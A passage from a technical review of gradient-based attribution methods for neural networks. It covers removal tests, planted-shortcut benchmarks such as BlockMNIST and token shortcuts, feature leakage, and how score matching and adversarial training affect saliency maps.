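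They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which depend only on how a method ranks the tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Llama-3.1-8B recovered its original answer much sooner when tokens were restored in order of raw saliency than in random order. The area under the curve of changed answers (lower is better) was 0.10 for raw saliency, 0.21 for random order and 0.19 for Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each token separately. On film reviews, however, Value Zeroing was better than raw saliency at restoring the answer, and deleting words in order of raw saliency changed the answer slightly less often than deleting them at random. A gradient took 0.63 seconds per film review, and Value Zeroing took 45 seconds.

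### Fifteen image methods on nine measures

Image classifiers allow more comparisons, since researchers can also check whether a map's high scores lie on the object. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, used nine measures to compare fifteen methods on three image datasets and two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer. Five of the measures test faithfulness by changing pixels, three test whether high scores lie on the object, and one tests whether the map changes when the researcher asks about a different class.

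The table gives the ranks of some of the thirteen entries that cover both classifiers, where 1 is best. A few entries are the same method run with different amounts of computation. "Monotonicity" is the rank correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the effects of changing those pixels. "On the object" is the share of top-scoring pixels that fall inside the object's outline or box.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Monotonicity | On the object | Changes with class |
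|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient without signs | 13 | 6 | 6 (tied) | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient × Input | 8 | 10 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 12 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 10 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The top method is the same across the measures, but the rankings of most others differ. Gradient × Input ranges from first to last. The differences can be larger for a single network. On flower photographs with the convolutional network, the absolute value of the gradient ranked first of sixteen entries on insertion and thirteenth on deletion, while the signed gradient ranked last on insertion. A researcher could therefore make gradients look good or bad by choosing the measure.

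Guided backpropagation was good at putting its scores on the object, but its maps for two different classes were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that the method partly copies the input image.

The top-ranked method averages ordinary Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise baselines, with 100 steps for each. It ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Kavak and Wachinger proposed this method, but they also compared it with an alternative that used the same 1,600 steps to average many paths from a single noise baseline. Varying the baseline was significantly better in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one. Averaging gradients over a wide region of input space therefore scored better on these tests than using a single local gradient.

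A good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate scores. One of the nine measures replaces random sets of about 5% of the input values and correlates the sum of their scores with the fall in the output. The average correlation was 0.006 for the gradient's absolute value and 0.21 for the winning method. Scattered changes to pixels probably cause damage that no attribution could predict, but correlations this low still give no reason to treat a score as an estimate of how far the output would fall.

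### What beating a random order establishes

Gradient rankings have consistently beaten random ones in removal tests across many models and tasks, even though removing a token is a far larger change than the one a gradient describes. A ranking unrelated to the model's behaviour would do no better on average than a random one, so the gradients must contain information about which tokens affect the output. This conclusion is weaker than the one in *Jacobian Scopes*, that good results on removal imply that "local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance".

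"Reliable" is too strong for the evidence. Plain gradients did no better than chance inside the passages that Jantsch and colleagues used, and Gemma's results depended heavily on the filler. Random removal is also easy to beat, even without any information about the words themselves. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, five of which matter, and four of those five are among the last 20. A ranking that puts the last 20 tokens first, in random order, will have an average of two of the five in its top ten, four times as many as a completely random ranking.

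*Jacobian Scopes* doesn't compare its scores with a ranking by position, so the size of this effect is unknown. It reports that the first tokens of a prompt can get inflated scores because many attention heads send spare attention to them, whatever those tokens are. Removing such a token may disrupt the model even if its meaning is irrelevant to the prediction. The output does depend on that token, but not in the way most people want an explanation to show.

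Even a successful removal test leaves open what the model has learned about the removed word. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.2 describes someone as "liberal", and the gradient gives the word "Columbia" a high score. If removing "Columbia" made "liberal" less likely, that would confirm that the word mattered in this sentence. It wouldn't show whether the model generally associates the university with liberal politics, or whether another university or any other word in that position would have had the same effect.

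## Tests where the right answer was planted

Removal tests have no known right answer to check an attribution against. When an attribution does badly, it may have picked the wrong words, or the model may handle damaged inputs badly. An experimenter can create a known right answer by rigging the training data so that only one feature predicts the label, and then confirming that the trained model relies on that feature. A good attribution should give it the highest score.

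### Making sure the model uses the signal

If every photograph of one bird species has a watermark, a classifier can still learn to recognise the bird instead. Zhou and colleagues therefore randomised the labels first, keeping each photograph's label with probability r and otherwise flipping it. They then watermarked every photograph whose new label was "positive". A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. On 200 test photographs, guessing would get 95% right less than once in 10⁴³ attempts, so a classifier that does this well must be using the watermark.

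This makes the planted answer a fact about the model as well as the data. It doesn't show how the model uses the watermark, and several disputes below depend on that.

### Are pixels with large gradients more informative?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind raw saliency, that inputs with larger gradients matter more to a prediction than inputs with smaller ones. They began with ordinary images and no planted answer, using a measure they call DiffROAR:

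1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the predicted logit's gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new classifier on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

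A random ranking scores zero on average. If the new classifiers reach 60% accuracy with the top pixels and 65% with the bottom ones, DiffROAR is −5 points, and the pixels with the *smallest* gradients are more informative.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected | Positive | More strongly positive |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Fully connected | About zero for most k | Positive |
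| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| Photographs in ten broad groups (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Three other image networks gave similar results. With 20% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. The next section discusses why adversarial training helps so much.

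A negative score is worse than any result from the removal tests on language models, but DiffROAR has the same weaknesses as ROAR. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the new classifiers may learn different features from the original one. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class, for example if the pixels with the smallest gradients trace the outline of an object. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but noise doesn't necessarily hide the outline either.

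### A digit on top or at the bottom

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST so that they would know which part of each image mattered for classification. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block always contains the same drawing, a square with two diagonals, and gives no information about the label. The two blocks are equally likely to be on top.

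Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. This happened with both a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, and also with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits at once.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient on the null block came from other images, in which the digit was in that position. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of networks trained on this version highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the only change was where the digit could appear. They also ruled out that the highlights were left over from the random initial weights.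 The gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large.

### A detector with the same weights in both places

Leakage doesn't require a deep network. Consider a linear detector that applies the same weights w to the top and bottom halves of an image:

f(x) = w · x_top + w · x_bottom

The model's gradient is (w, w) for every image, so it is the same for both halves wherever the digit is. Suppose each half has two pixels, the digit 0 is (1, 0), the digit 1 is (0, 1), and the null drawing is (1, 1). With w = (1, −1), a 0 contributes 1 to the output, a 1 contributes −1, and the null drawing contributes nothing. The table shows an image with a 0 on top.

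| | Top half (the digit) | Bottom half (the null drawing) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Length of the gradient | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Each pixel times its gradient | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sum of those products | 1 | 0 |

The gradient on the bottom half is correct, because replacing the null drawing with another 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. It shows what the detector has learned to look for in that half. But a person who reads the map as an explanation of *this* image would wrongly conclude that the null drawing influenced the result.

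Multiplying the gradient by the input can fix this in two situations. If the bottom half were blank, every product there would be zero. If it isn't blank, the products can still cancel when summed, as they do in the last row. The usual Gradient × Input score for text sums the products over the coordinates of each token's embedding. An image map normally shows each pixel separately, so the 1 and the −1 both remain visible.

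BlockMNIST's null block isn't blank, and multiplying the gradient by the input didn't stop the null block from being highlighted. Shah and colleagues also tried Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers a small square of the image and measures the effect on the output. All five methods highlighted the null block in ordinary networks. When the digit was always in the top block, they all highlighted the digit, though relevance propagation still marked the null block in the ResNet-18.

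Occlusion's failure is surprising because the method measures real changes in the output and uses no gradient. The toy detector suggests why. Setting the first null pixel to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting the second to zero raises it by 1, but setting both to zero has no effect. Shah and colleagues checked that removing the *whole* null block didn't change the predictions, but parts of the block could still push the logit in opposite directions. If they do, some of the highlights in the null block are accurate, and BlockMNIST's answer key is too simple.

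### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can result from optimal training. In their simplified dataset, each input consists of d blocks of numbers, and the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the blocks, contains y·u plus a little noise, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every other block, including all those in the second half, contains only noise, whose length is below 1/(10d).

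The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is infinitely wide. An earlier theorem shows that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among all networks whose weights have the same total size, this is one for which the smallest score in favour of a correct label is as large as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, on every input, has

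- the same non-zero length in every block of the first half, and
- a length of zero in every block of the second half.

The gradient distinguishes places where the signal can occur from places where it never does, but it doesn't reveal where the signal is in a particular input.

The case with ten single-number blocks and no noise shows how this comes about. Each input then has a single 1 or −1 somewhere in its first five positions. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

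f(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

This equals 2s for any s between −1 and 1. The network could be nonlinear, but on this data it behaves like the linear detector with equal weights everywhere.

Equal weights are best because the margin depends on the worst case. A signal in position i gets a score proportional to the weight on that position, so the smallest weight determines the margin. Five weights of 1 have squares that add up to 5, as do weights of 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but the smallest weight is 1 in the first set and 0.5 in the second. According to the proof, a network can't get a larger margin by assigning separate units to each position and keeping them inactive when the signal is elsewhere, even though this would prevent leakage.

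As the theorem predicts, a trained network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test input correctly, and its gradient was equally large at all five possible positions. The theorem doesn't show that every max-margin classifier leaks, and it doesn't cover deep networks or networks with attention.

Gradient × Input would work almost perfectly on this dataset. With ten blocks, the noise is so small that any block without the signal scores at most about 1% of what the signal block scores. The theorem therefore counts against using the gradient's size alone, and BlockMNIST is better evidence about methods that multiply by the input. Token embeddings are like BlockMNIST because an irrelevant word still has an embedding of ordinary length rather than a vector of zeros.

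### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that the length of the gradient did better than the dot product for BERT. This is unexpected because words can appear almost anywhere in a sentence, which ought to make leakage a serious problem for text classifiers. Leakage should hurt the length of the gradient more than the dot product, which allows cancellation.

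They added new tokens to the vocabulary, here called #0 and #1, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- *Single token*: #0 or #1 alone determines the label.
- *Token in context*: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They planted each shortcut in three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Each time, they added examples with the shortcut to the original data, making the dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that need more than one token, they also scattered single special tokens through the original examples without changing the labels. Otherwise, a model might have treated any text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

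Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have predicted the label. Training with the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points.

Precision is the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows the average over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

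| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the gradient's coordinates | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Length of the gradient (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × Input (dot product) | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.83 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the same gradient vectors scored 0.98 or 0.42, depending only on how the researchers reduced each vector to one number. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found planted single tokens only 12–13% of the time. Choosing logits or probabilities as the output mattered much less, and made almost no difference for any method based on a single gradient.

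Normalisation probably explains the poor results of the mean and the dot product, since BERT, like ModernBERT, applies LayerNorm right after its embedding layer. It can also explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as Gradient × Input, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations, whether it averaged 100 gradients or 1,000. If the path shrinks everything that enters the LayerNorm, the output stays nearly constant and all the gradients grow by the same factor, so averaging them doesn't change the ranking.

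It is less obvious why the gradient's length did so well, since leakage should have made it large at many positions. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. Attention may also help, because the gradient that reaches a token through a head's values is multiplied by the token's attention weight. A position with a low weight therefore gets little of that gradient, even if the shortcut appeared there in other texts. The detector in the previous example lacks this mechanism because its weights are the same for every input.

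Embedding length could also explain the 0.98. Normalisation gives shorter embeddings longer gradients, and the planted tokens were new to BERT. If their embeddings were shorter than those of ordinary words, their gradients would tend to be longer whether or not the model used them. A new token with no connection to the label would have been a useful control.

Performance on a simple shortcut was a poor guide to performance on a slightly harder one. For the LSTM on long film reviews, Gradient × Input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token depended on context. Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient gave a precision of 0.50 on this harder task, usually because one of the two planted tokens ranked near the top and the other much further down. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

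A question-answering test like the one Achtibat and colleagues ran on Mixtral partly provides an answer key for current language models, because the answer's position in the passage is known. But the model could be answering from memory unless the experimenter also changes the answer in the passage and the output changes to match.

### Artefacts planted in photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers to tell similar bird species apart, with random labels and one of five planted artefacts: a watermark, a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels. They analysed the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They measured how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the region where the artefact could appear. A perfect method would score close to 100%, and a random map would score the percentage of the image that the region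 covers.

None of the five methods, which included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently put close to 100% of its attribution on the artefact. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. For most methods and artefacts, the share didn't clearly rise as a classifier became more accurate during training, even though the classifier could only improve by using the artefact.

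This measure is much stricter than precision. Suppose the artefact covers 10% of the pixels and the gradient there is five times as large as everywhere else. Ranking pixels by gradient size puts every artefact pixel first, but the artefact's share of the total is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, because the small gradients elsewhere add up. A low share can therefore mean that a map is noisy rather than wrong about what matters most. Someone searching the map for an unexpected artefact still has to cope with that noise.

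Methods often did better on photographs with a watermark than on those without one. A classifier can predict "negative" because it finds no watermark, and a correct map would then highlight an ordinary patch of background. Zhou and colleagues warn that maps may mislead people about why a classifier makes such predictions.

### Known faults and unknown ones

In practice, people hope attributions will reveal faults nobody planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to recognise them.

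The researchers then measured how closely attribution maps matched an ideal map with all its weight on the background. On SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, the plain gradient scored 0.62, SmoothGrad 0.63, Gradient × Input 0.69 and Integrated Gradients 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. They concluded that these methods can detect reliance on a background.

Zhou and colleagues dispute the planted answer. They trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. It had learned both cues, so an attribution that highlights the dog isn't necessarily wrong. Even the background can reveal the animal, because cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. Randomising the labels would have avoided the problem of two cues, since the animal would then have predicted nothing.

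The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. When they saw maps made with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway.

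These testers could see the suspicious background in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

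With both types of network, they could test three things:

- *Known signal*: does the spurious network's map highlight the tag when the tag is present?
- *Unknown signal*: do the two networks have different maps for images *without* the tag?
- *False alarm*: does the normal network's map highlight the tag, even though the network ignores it?

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation could all detect a visible signal, such as the tag or the stripes, when the tester knew about it. They were less effective at detecting the blurred background. All were prone to false alarms, and none could conclusively reveal a signal the tester didn't know about. Yang had already reported that some methods are more likely than others to mark irrelevant features as important.

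Feature leakage ought to help detect unknown signals. If a gradient highlights the places where a signal lies in other images, then an X-ray without a tag could still have a large gradient in the corner where tags usually appear. The results suggest that leakage wasn't strong enough to help, but the measure would easily miss this effect because it used SSIM over the whole map, and a hospital tag covers only a small part of an X-ray.

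The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. SmoothGrad didn't help participants detect the faulty models, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible planted signals. Only a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance helped, and only with visible signals that participants already knew about.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a score for how well any type of explanation reveals unknown signals, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for this. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical test may find a consistent difference between two networks' maps that no person would notice, and an auditor who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare it with.

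### Tests from 2026

Researchers still use artificial data for this purpose, but they rely less on guesses about what a model should have learned. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) derive the right answer from the trained model itself. They change one part of an input, run the model again and take the change in output as that part's true importance. Because they generate the data, they can ensure the changed input is one the model might have seen in training.

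One of their datasets contains black-and-white silhouettes of cartoon birds, and the change removes a part such as the beak or a wing. Another is a table with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the change lowers one feature by a single step. The first column of results gives the overlap between the attribution and the true importance for the silhouettes, where 1 is a perfect match. The second shows how well the attribution separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. The third gives the overlap for the table.

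| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, separation | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The plain gradient is almost perfect on the table and no better than chance at separating the pixels of the silhouettes. This follows from the questions. Lowering a feature x_j by 0.01 changes the output by

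f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂x_j

so the table's answer key is the gradient itself, apart from a constant and a small error due to curvature. It asks the nudge question, and Integrated Gradients does worse because it compares the input with a distant baseline. Removing a bird's wing is a large change, so the silhouettes ask the replacement question. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the gradient's good result to the simplicity of the table, but the size of the step is a better explanation.

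The gap on the silhouettes overstates the difference between methods. KernelSHAP and LIME had help on the second measure because they started by dividing each image into regions, which separated the bird from the empty background. On the first measure, every method was far from a perfect match, and gradients did slightly better than LIME.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used a planted answer to test common measures of attribution quality. They put filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They drew the scenes from the same set for every class, so the scenes contained no clue to the label. The networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers then checked which measures agreed with the known position of the shape.

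Average Drop, a widely used measure, agreed least with the planted shapes. It multiplies the image by the map and records how much the model's confidence falls. A map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well on it as real attribution methods, but got a low score on the ROAD test of Rong and colleagues. A measure by Domeniconi and colleagues that combines ROAD with two others agreed best with the planted shapes, though on pictures of cartoon birds it did no better than ROAD alone. Some disagreement between removal tests may therefore come from poor measures rather than from the attributions.

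### How far the results carry over

A planted signal is usually simpler than what a model learns from ordinary data. It predicts the label perfectly, takes up a fixed region or a few tokens, and often looks unlike anything else in the dataset. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its fully synthetic images and networks may look primitive, but argues that they serve as a laboratory for examining a method before it is deployed.

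The defence is stronger for failures than for successes. If a method can't find a token that alone determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle pattern spread over a paragraph. But finding that token proves little about harder cases, as the LSTM's results with context-dependent shortcuts show. Even a failure may be specific to one type of network. Gradient × Input looks nearly useless on BERT and good on the LSTM, so neither result can be assumed to hold for current language models, most of which normalise their embeddings differently from BERT.

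A model can also use a planted signal in a way the experimenter didn't foresee. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative if there is no watermark there. For a negative image, the correct attribution would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that accepts only the bottom edge would count this as an error. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting attribution anywhere an artefact could have appeared. But a map that leaks attribution from one possible position to another also passes, so the gradients in Shah and colleagues' theorem would get a perfect score.

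The two tests give different results because they measure different things. Shah and colleagues want to know where the evidence is in one image, while Zhou and colleagues want to know whether the model depends on a kind of artefact at all. Someone checking a medical classifier for watermarks may need only the second answer, and a gradient that marks every place where a watermark could be would be good enough. For such uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a similar model that is certain to rely on a known artefact, and checking that the chosen method finds it before applying the method to the real model.

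## How training changes the structure of gradients

Ordinary training optimises a network for correct predictions and places almost no direct constraint on its gradients. Yet the gradients of image classifiers often trace recognisable objects. In Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR tests, adversarial training made the pixels with the largest gradients much more informative. Several groups, nearly all working with images, have changed how they train networks to find out where this structure comes from.

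### Logits as a hidden model of the data

Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the softmax output, so single-logit gradients could be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that they look orderly because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like.

To read logits this way, define the joint probability of an image x and a class i as

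p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax, because Z cancels. Neither Z nor the frequency of the class depends on x, so

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇f_i(x)

On this reading, the gradient of a logit points towards images that are more typical of the class.

The direction towards more typical images of a class can differ from the direction towards images that the network classifies more confidently. Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed around 1 in class A and around −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Logits that match these distributions are f_A = −(x − 1)²/2 and f_B = −(x + 1)²/2. At x = 3, the gradient of f_A is −2, because a smaller x would be more typical of class A. But the difference between the logits is 2x, so a smaller x would also lower the classifier's confidence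 in A. A network with logits of 2x for A and 0 for B makes the same predictions, but the gradient of its logit for A is +2.

If the proposal is correct, an orderly logit gradient mainly reflects what the network has learned about images and may reveal little about how it chooses between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this and advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers.

### Raising and lowering the alignment

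To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret used score matching, a method from 2005 for fitting the gradient of a log-density to data. Nobody knows the true gradient for photographs, but integration by parts turns the squared error into an expression that doesn't contain it, apart from a constant:

average over real images of [ trace(∇²f_i(x)) + ½‖∇f_i(x)‖² ]

The trace is the sum of the logit's curvatures. Minimising the first term makes the logit curve downwards around real images, and minimising the second makes it flat there, so real images end up near local maxima of the logit. For one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance s² and a model −ax²/2, the expression is −a + ½a²s², which is lowest at a = 1/s², the correct value for a normal distribution.

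Computing the trace exactly is too slow, so they estimated it from the change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. The network learns to give noisy copies lower logits than the originals. They also had to penalise very large traces, because the network could otherwise make the logit spike infinitely sharply at every training image.

One experiment compared four versions of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training, and the second added score matching. The third added "anti-score-matching", which rewarded upward curvature to make the network's hidden model of the image distribution worse. The fourth added only a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The test of each hidden model started from random images, changed them by following the gradient of a class logit, and checked whether a separately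 trained classifier recognised the class in the results.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy each network lost. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks, whose gradient maps also looked cleanest, lost the least, and the anti-score-matched network, whose maps looked noisiest, lost the most.

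The gradients improved when alignment rose and got worse when it fell, as the proposal predicts. But the treatments also changed how smooth the networks were. The gradient penalty has no term that rewards hills around real images, yet it produced more recognisable images than score matching did, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Smoothness may therefore explain much of the result.

The outcome also depended heavily on the settings. In 7 of the 20 combinations they tried for score matching, the separate classifier recognised fewer generated images than it did for the ordinary network. With the best combination, it recognised 85.64% of the generated images and the network's accuracy was 75.37%, so accuracy need not fall by as much as six points. They leave open why ordinary training produces any alignment, but suggest that standard optimisers may implicitly keep gradients small.

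### Why bounded attacks penalise the L1 norm

Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Each pixel can usually change by at most ε.

Let g be the gradient of the error. A small change δ raises the error by about g·δ, to which each pixel contributes g_jδ_j. The most harmful choice is δ_j = ε when g_j is positive and −ε when it is negative, so

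largest rise ≈ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

Training on the worst case therefore adds a penalty of roughly ε times the gradient's L1 norm. If the rule instead limits the total length of δ, the most harmful change points along g, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's ordinary length, ‖g‖₂. For g = (3, −4), the two penalties are 7ε and 5ε.

An L1 penalty favours gradients with many zeros. Suppose the evidence for a class raises one input by 2 and another by 1, and a linear model's output must rise by 2, so that 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights with the smallest L1 norm are (1, 0), while those with the smallest L2 norm are (0.8, 0.4). The L1 penalty therefore sets the second input's weight to zero, even though that input contains evidence for the class.

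This derivation assumes that the error is nearly linear over the whole range of permitted changes. For example, the ripple 0.001·sin(1,000,000x) has slopes of up to 1,000, so with ε = 0.03 the formula gives a penalty of up to 30, but an attacker can gain at most 0.002 from it. Adversarial training penalizes large changes in the output, so it penalizes steep slopes only when they extend far enough to cause such changes.

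Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more rigorous version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the numbers of neurons and training examples grow without limit, and ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that makes the best possible predictions. Among all such classifiers, it has the lowest sum of the average L1 norm of its gradient and a measure of its complexity. The proof uses an objective that matches standard adversarial training only for certain error measures, and the result doesn't cover deep networks.

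Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with Hoyer's formula,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where d is the number of inputs. It gives 0 when all components are equally large and 1 when only one is non-zero. For networks with one hidden layer that told frogs from ships, sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without the penalty on weights. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the proof.

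This is a clear increase, but pure noise is just as sparse by this measure. A vector of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers, one for each colour value in one of these photographs, would score about 0.21. Hoyer's formula doesn't depend on where the large values are, so it can't show that a map is meaningful.

Sparsity also rose with ε in deeper networks, both on CIFAR-10 and on the larger photographs of ImageNet. As the theory predicts, training against attacks limited by total length didn't increase sparsity in CIFAR-10 networks. Most gradient components were close to zero but very few were exactly zero, so the gradients weren't strictly sparse. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also had sparser, more structured gradient maps for wrong classes, such as "goldfish" and "tennis ball" for a photograph of a hummingbird. A sparse, structured map therefore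 isn't evidence that the image contains that class.

### Gradients along the data manifold

Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because training against length-limited attacks also makes gradients look cleaner. A second explanation assumes that realistic images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The directions along the surface at a given image make up its tangent space. A small move in one of these directions might slant a handwritten digit, while a move in almost any other direction adds static.

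In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed that an attribution can be meaningful only if it lies largely in the tangent space of the image manifold. To test this on images whose manifold they knew exactly, they trained a generative network on handwritten digits and used it to generate new ones, with 10 numbers controlling all 1,024 pixels. They then measured what fraction of an attribution's length remained after projecting it onto the 10 tangent directions.

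| Attribution | Fraction in tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 |
| Gradient × Input, ordinary training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

The squared lengths of a vector's two parts add up to its own squared length, so a fraction of 0.31 means that about a tenth of the squared length lies along the manifold, compared with nearly half for 0.68.

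People preferred attributions with a larger tangent fraction. When participants compared two attributions for the same digit, they called the one with the larger fraction more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. When asked which attribution better highlighted the object in CIFAR-10 photographs, they chose Gradient × Input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. The second result is weaker evidence because multiplying by the input puts the picture itself into the map.

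Alignment with the manifold had little to do with how well a network had learned its task. It started at chance, rose quickly early in training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Networks trained on random labels also learned some properties of the manifold, which must have come from the images alone. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate even if almost half its gradients lie in the tangent space and almost half are perpendicular to it.

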